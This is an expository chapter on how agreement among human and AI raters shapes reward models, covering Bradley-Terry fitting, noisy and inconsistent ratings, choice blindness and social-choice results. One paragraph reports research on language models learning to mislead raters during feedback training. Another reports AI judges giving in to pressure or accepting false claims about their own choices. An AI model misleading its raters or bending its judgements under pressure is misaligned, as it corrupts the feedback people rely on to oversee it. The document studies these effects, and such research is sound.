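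Appointing neutral judges of the facts would not entirely remove the problem. Some reformers have proposed a "science court", where experts would argue about the facts of a public controversy and leave the policy decision to others. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, notes that it is hard to prove that something has no effect. His example is the claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Judges might find no good evidence of harm, but they could hardly prove that the juice was harmless.

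Whether judges should call the juice safe depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly allowing it is nine times as bad as wrongly banning it, a ban is justified whenever the probability of harm is above 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two judges who both put the probability at 20 percent could therefore give opposite verdicts because they weigh the mistakes differently.

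In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), the philosopher Heather Douglas uses this kind of reasoning to argue that values have a legitimate role within science. Most people already accepted that values should influence which projects scientists choose and how they treat human subjects. Douglas argues that scientists should also consider the consequences of error when they decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

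The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in the 1950s that scientists can report a probability and let others choose the threshold. In the apple juice case, both judges could report 20 percent. This removes one value judgement from their answer, but others may remain, because they still had to decide which studies to trust and when to stop looking for more evidence.

A question's wording can also make it hard to separate facts from values. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "cruel" describes and evaluates at the same time, so we can't neatly divide its meaning into a fact and an attitude. "Serious injury", "national welfare" and η in the discount formula raise similar difficulties. Drupp and colleagues note that η can represent either an ethical aversion to inequality or people's observed willingness to shift consumption over time. Two experts who both set η to 1 may therefore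 be answering different questions.

Putnam rejected the idea that every statement is either entirely factual or entirely evaluative, but he allowed that we can still distinguish facts from values for particular purposes. Often an observer needs to separate only the points on which a decision depends. For example, the Denver experts might have disagreed about what counts as a serious injury, but someone could have asked them how often each bullet would cause a wound that needed surgery. People could then have debated how much such wounds mattered without first settling what "serious" means.

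## What agreement among raters teaches a reward model

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback show a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, two answers to the same question and record which one the rater prefers. They don't usually ask about facts and values separately. They then use only the raters' choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and train the system to produce high-scoring answers. Two groups who make the same choices for different reasons therefore produce the same scores.

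### From votes to a score

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds in favour of A are therefore e^d, where d is the gap r(A) − r(B). Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and nine prefer A. The best fit gives A odds of 9:1, so the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

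If all ten prefer A, no reward gap fits best, because a larger gap always fits better. A gap of 2.2 makes each choice 90 percent probable, and a gap of 4.6 makes it 99 percent probable. The usual remedy is to penalise large rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards from the average log-probability of the choices. If A and B are the only answers, a unanimous vote then produces a gap of about 3.9 when λ is 0.01 and about 2.1 when λ is 0.1. The developers choose λ, so how much unanimity counts depends partly on their choice.

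Developers rarely have ten votes on the same pair of answers. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the standard procedure assumes that raters are interchangeable and that one rating per pair is therefore enough. With only one rating per pair, agreement affects the reward model mainly when different raters make similar choices about many similar answers.

### The same gap for different reasons

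Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. Answer A gives the wrong year in one sentence, while answer B gives the right year in three paragraphs. Nine of ten raters prefer A because they like short answers and don't mind a small error. In another group, nine of ten raters care only about accuracy and prefer A because they think its year is correct. A reward model fitted to either group's choices scores A 2.2 higher than B.

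If everyone now sees the bridge's records, the raters who like short answers will still prefer A. The nine who cared about accuracy will switch to B, joining the one rater who had already checked the date. A mixed group could have five raters who like brevity, four who are mistaken about the date and one who has checked it. This group also starts at nine to one, but it splits evenly after the correction, and the gap falls to zero.

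A large gap suggests that the raters made few random mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a mistake they all share. Suppose every rater prefers A, and a software fault swaps one recorded choice in ten. The gap is again ln 9. If the fault swaps three in ten, the gap shrinks to ln(7/3), or about 0.85, but A stays ahead until half the records are wrong. If all the raters make the same mistake, the gap remains large and the wrong answer has the higher reward.

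Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, on a public set of human comparisons after randomly swapping up to half of the choices. Swapping about 16 percent of the choices halved the smaller model's average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33 percent. But swapping 10 percent reduced accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order, by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

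Which choices were wrong mattered more. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of choices that were closest calls, 40 percent of the smaller model's preferences flipped, compared with 23 percent when he swapped the clearest ones. He also used the damaged reward models to pick the best answer to a question from up to 64 candidates. With half the choices swapped, the picks were no better than random, even though the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

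### Right values and wrong beliefs

The experiment with driving videos, which linked people's preferences to their beliefs about a car's abilities, relied on fairly select data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only the answers they said they were extremely confident about.

Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated raters to measure how much harm a false belief does. An agent crosses a grid of 49 squares towards a goal worth 200 points and loses 200 if it steps off a cliff. Some of its moves are random. The raters all want it to score well, but they may be wrong about how often it moves at random.

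| Random moves the raters assume | Agent's score with none | With 10% | With 30% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

An agent usually did best when raters were right about how often it moved at random. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time, which did better when raters thought it never moved at random. Raters who overestimated an unreliable agent approved of routes close to the cliff, and the agent learned to take those routes and often fell. A panel of such raters could share both values and beliefs and still teach the agent something none of them wanted.

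Training a language model can also make raters' beliefs about its answers less accurate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can learn to mislead people through training on human feedback. Suppose six of ten raters notice the mistake in an answer and prefer a correct one, while the other four prefer the incorrect answer. A reward model fitted to their choices would score the correct answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If training makes such mistakes harder to spot, so that only one rater notices, the reward model would score the incorrect answer higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The raters now agree more, even though their values are the same and their judgements are worse.

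### Ratings without a settled opinion

So far we have assumed that raters have reasons for their preferences. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in two datasets on AI systems. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and rated the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points.

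Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms they examined three pairs of paraphrased requests, and 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and another version of it 0.

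To find out why scores changed, they examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They classified 57 percent as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 32 percent were preferences that people seemed to have formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

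These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how many ratings overall don't reflect a preference. The classification also relied partly on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, but some people may have used the scale differently on different days.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

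The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so a test of consistency may favour people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their tests also can't detect that two raters interpret a question differently if each is consistent, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

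Raters can be unanimous even when they have no opinion. If ten raters don't care which answer is better and all choose the one on the left, the reward model learns as large a gap between the two answers' scores as it would if the raters had shared a strong conviction. If the developer randomized the order of the answers for each rater, the agreement would disappear.

### Defending the wrong answer

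Asking raters for their reasons isn't fully reliable, because people don't always know why they chose something. Wu's other experiments tested this with a method called choice blindness. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers, selected the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. On four of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer the person had rejected and described it as their choice.

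Participants missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't notice any. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name, the morning star, to the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it claimed that Lucifer was a planet. Some of the other reasons participants gave fitted the original choice better, so a few people may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap.

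Wu's result casts doubt on raters' explanations. If people can sincerely justify an answer they rejected, then ten raters who give the same reason afterwards may all have made it up on the spot. The result doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference data is wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and the original choices could have been sensible.

### When the raters are AI models

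Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because they cost less than people. Wu tested fifteen of them, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of answers each. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models almost never accepted the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. But the models still had access to their earlier explanations, so they could have detected the error just by comparing the texts. When Wu initially asked only for a choice, without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

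Wu also told the models correctly what they had chosen but pressured them to change it. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but these rates show how easily a panel could produce misleading agreement. If a developer's instructions to the judges hint at the preferred answer, ten models may all choose it because of that hint.

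Wu tested each model separately and did not measure whether the models made mistakes on the same pairs, which matters a great deal for a panel. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of comparisons. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.8 percent of comparisons, but if they share a weakness and always make the same mistakes, that rises to 20 percent. Models from different companies may have learned from similar texts, so a developer can't assume that their errors are independent. The developer could measure how often the judges are wrong together by testing them on questions with known answers.

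### Pooled raters and the Borda count

Reward models are usually trained on judgements from many people, with no record of who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data "hidden context", which includes a rater's identity, mood, values and information. They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

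Suppose five raters compare three answers, A, B and C. Three raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Share against each rival | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A majority of raters prefers answer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model gives B the highest reward because every rater prefers B to C. The agreement about B and C therefore reverses the order of A and B.

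This makes it more important to know why the raters agree. Suppose the three raters who like A best ranked C last only because they wrongly believed it contained an error. Once they learn the truth, they rank C above B. B's Borda count falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50 percent, and A now has the highest reward. Correcting a belief about C has reversed the order of A and B in the reward, even though no rater changed their mind about which of those two is better.

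The three raters could get the same result by lying. If they want A to win, they can claim to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Someone who saw only the new votes couldn't tell whether the raters had learned something or were lying.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. If the information makes 80 percent of customers worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 percent better off by 20 units each, the average gain is 3.2 units per customer. But customers vote four to one against it, so the chatbot learns to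 leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from anonymous comparisons alone.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. They add that the result depends on which answers the developers sample. In the example with five raters, B comes first only if C makes up more than 20 percent of the sampled answers. If the developers included fewer answers like C, the system would favour A, even with unlimited data from the same people.

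### Learning only from unanimous votes

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single system for everyone should maximise the average reward across different types of user. They found a direct training method that does this if every type judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They also proved that no method of this kind can reliably find the best system while using pairs on which the types disagree.

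Agreement alone can reveal an average of conflicting values because the Bradley-Terry model treats choices as partly random. Suppose one type of user values A 2 units more than B, while another values it 1 unit less. The first chooses A about 88 percent of the time and the second about 27 percent. They both choose A in about 24 percent of cases and both choose B in about 9 percent, a ratio of exactly e before rounding. Fitting the model to the unanimous cases therefore gives a gap of 1 between A and B, which is the sum of 2 and −1, or twice their average.

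The two types of rater want opposite things here, so whenever they agree, one of them has chosen against its usual preference. Their agreement is informative only through how often it happens in each direction. A single unanimous vote would be very weak evidence about whether they share values.

The method discards about two thirds of the comparisons in this example, and it would discard more if there were more types. It also does not protect against a mistake that every type makes, because the votes it affects are often unanimous. Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers who want to use all the data have to train a separate reward model for each type of user, which costs more.

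### When the reward model overrules everyone

If a reward model can give each answer any score, the Borda count respects unanimity, because an answer that every rater ranks above another also does at least as well against all the rest. But real reward models have to score answers outside their training data, so they work from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that add up an answer's features with fixed weights. They proved that, for these models, Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad class of similar methods can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

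The proof uses six answers in three similar pairs. In a version with invented numbers, seven raters value detail at 1 per unit and warmth at 4 per unit. Three raters value detail at −1 per unit and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the seven | Value to the three | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 1.68 |
| A2 | 2.9 | 1 | 6.9 | −2.9 | 1.62 |
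| B1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.15 |
| B2 | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.09 |
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.48 |

All ten raters prefer C2 to C1, but C1 gets the higher reward. Seven of the ten prefer A1 to B1, which differ only in detail. B1 beats C1 by the same margin, although B1 is warmer as well as more detailed. Warmth therefore seems to add almost nothing, and the best fit gives it a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.53 for detail. C2 gets a lower reward than C1 because it is slightly less detailed, and its slightly greater warmth adds too little to make up the difference.

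Ge and colleagues regard respect for unanimity as a basic requirement, since every standard voting method meets it. They propose a rule that also meets it, never ranking an answer below one that every rater considers worse. The rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, as far as a weighted sum of features allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method, which violates unanimity less often than Bradley-Terry fitting does. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A real reward model learns its features as well as their weights, so it has more freedom than the model they study.

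They do not discuss spurious unanimity, but their example raises the question of whether overruling everyone is always a fault. The seven raters prefer C2 because it is warmer, even though it has less detail, while the three prefer it because it has less detail. Their reasons conflict as the cynics' and sentimentalists' did, so Mongin would not treat their agreement as binding. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would, because the raters agree on the facts.

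The reward model ranked C1 higher because it could not represent the raters' values accurately. It would treat a well-founded agreement the same way if the features happened to line up like this, so even on Mongin's view, it has not done what a careful observer would do.

The case for overruling raters is stronger when they are mistaken about the facts. Suppose ten raters prefer an answer because it cites a convincing study that doesn't exist. In thousands of other comparisons, raters who had looked up the sources rejected answers that cited invented studies, so the reward model has learned to give such answers a low score. It overrules the ten raters, who would probably be glad if they knew the study didn't exist. A rule that always respected unanimity would still rank that answer first. For factual questions, how often a reward model disagrees with unanimous raters is therefore a poor measure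 of its quality unless the raters were well informed.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one. Choosing a rule requires some view of why the raters' judgements matter.

### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three views of the raters' role. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the evidence model, they help the designers learn facts about the world or what a community thinks. On the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it will affect.

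Coyne uses these roles to explain that agreement among raters is a good check on their work when they are all trying to match the designers' wishes or an external fact, since differences are then probably errors. But if raters are supposed to represent a population's opinions or decide on its behalf, there is no reason to expect them to agree. The first three columns of the table follow Coyne's account, and the last is an inference from it.

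| Role | Example | What agreement can show | If it rests on a factual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | The raters have understood the designers | The designers can overrule it |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a dose of medicine is correct | The raters have probably found the right answer | It no longer supports the answer |
| Evidence about a community | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is acceptable | The view is widespread | The view is still widespread, but may change |
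| Authority | Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy | A representative group supports the decision | The group should hear the facts and decide again |

When raters' agreement is used as evidence about facts, their values don't matter, and the agreement is only as good as their information. If ten people who know nothing about medicine find a dose plausible, their agreement is little better evidence than one such person's opinion. When agreement is used to give a result authority, it matters in itself, much as it did for Nehring's investors, who were risking their own money. But a developer who hides relevant facts from the raters can hardly claim their authority for the result.

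Designers sometimes create agreement. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, it hired raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, and one of the tests had a rough threshold of 75 percent. Coyne considers this reasonable for extension, and OpenAI said that it was aligning the models to its own preferences. But agreement among raters selected this way can't show that the public shares their values, because people with other views were less likely to be hired.

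The same instructions can also lead raters to take on different roles. Coyne notes that OpenAI asked raters to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. One rater might follow company policy, another their own conscience, and a third what they think most people would accept. If all three choose the same answer, they appear to agree even though each has answered a different question.

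Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements about each quality separately, with raters, instructions and a method of counting chosen to suit it. For example, experts could check a chatbot's medical claims, while a random sample of the public decides how it should handle politics. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts towards the final score, and Coyne thinks the same three roles apply to that decision.

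### What a data collector can record

Besides each rater's choice, the most useful thing for a developer to record is probably what the rater believed, because it can make later disagreements easier to resolve. In the bridge example, the developer would only need to ask how likely each answer was to have the right date. Raters who prefer A and think its date is 90 percent likely to be right may prefer it for that reason, but if they put the probability at 10 percent, they must like A for some other reason.

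To inform raters' beliefs about the system itself, Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling them about its known limits or periodically showing them its current behaviour during training. The developer could then record which version each rater had seen.

Raters' reasons are worth recording too, but choice blindness suggests caution about explanations that people give after they have chosen. Wu recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. They could say how much they care about accuracy and length, for example, which would also help researchers notice when their choices don't match their criteria.

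It is also important to record whether the raters could see sources, the system's full log or only its final answer. A list of the pages each rater opened would show how much their evidence overlapped. For AI judges, the equivalent information is the exact instructions, the model and version, and whether any judge saw another's verdict.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding unstable ratings by repeating some items on another day, rewording them without changing the meaning, and showing answers in random order. They think even a small set of repeated items would help, so developers wouldn't have to do this for every comparison. The data should also show which judgements came from the same person, because otherwise nobody can tell an inconsistent rater from two raters who disagree.

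The most direct test is to let a random half of the raters check the facts, as in the example of the traffic survey, and to record everyone's judgements before and after. Suppose 200 raters prefer A. Half of them see the bridge's records before they judge again, and the other half judge again without seeing them, because some people change their answers anyway. If 60 of the informed raters switch to B but only 10 of the others do, seeing the records probably changed about 50 raters' minds. The remaining 40 informed raters still prefer A after seeing that its date is wrong, so their second vote is much better evidence of what they value than their first.
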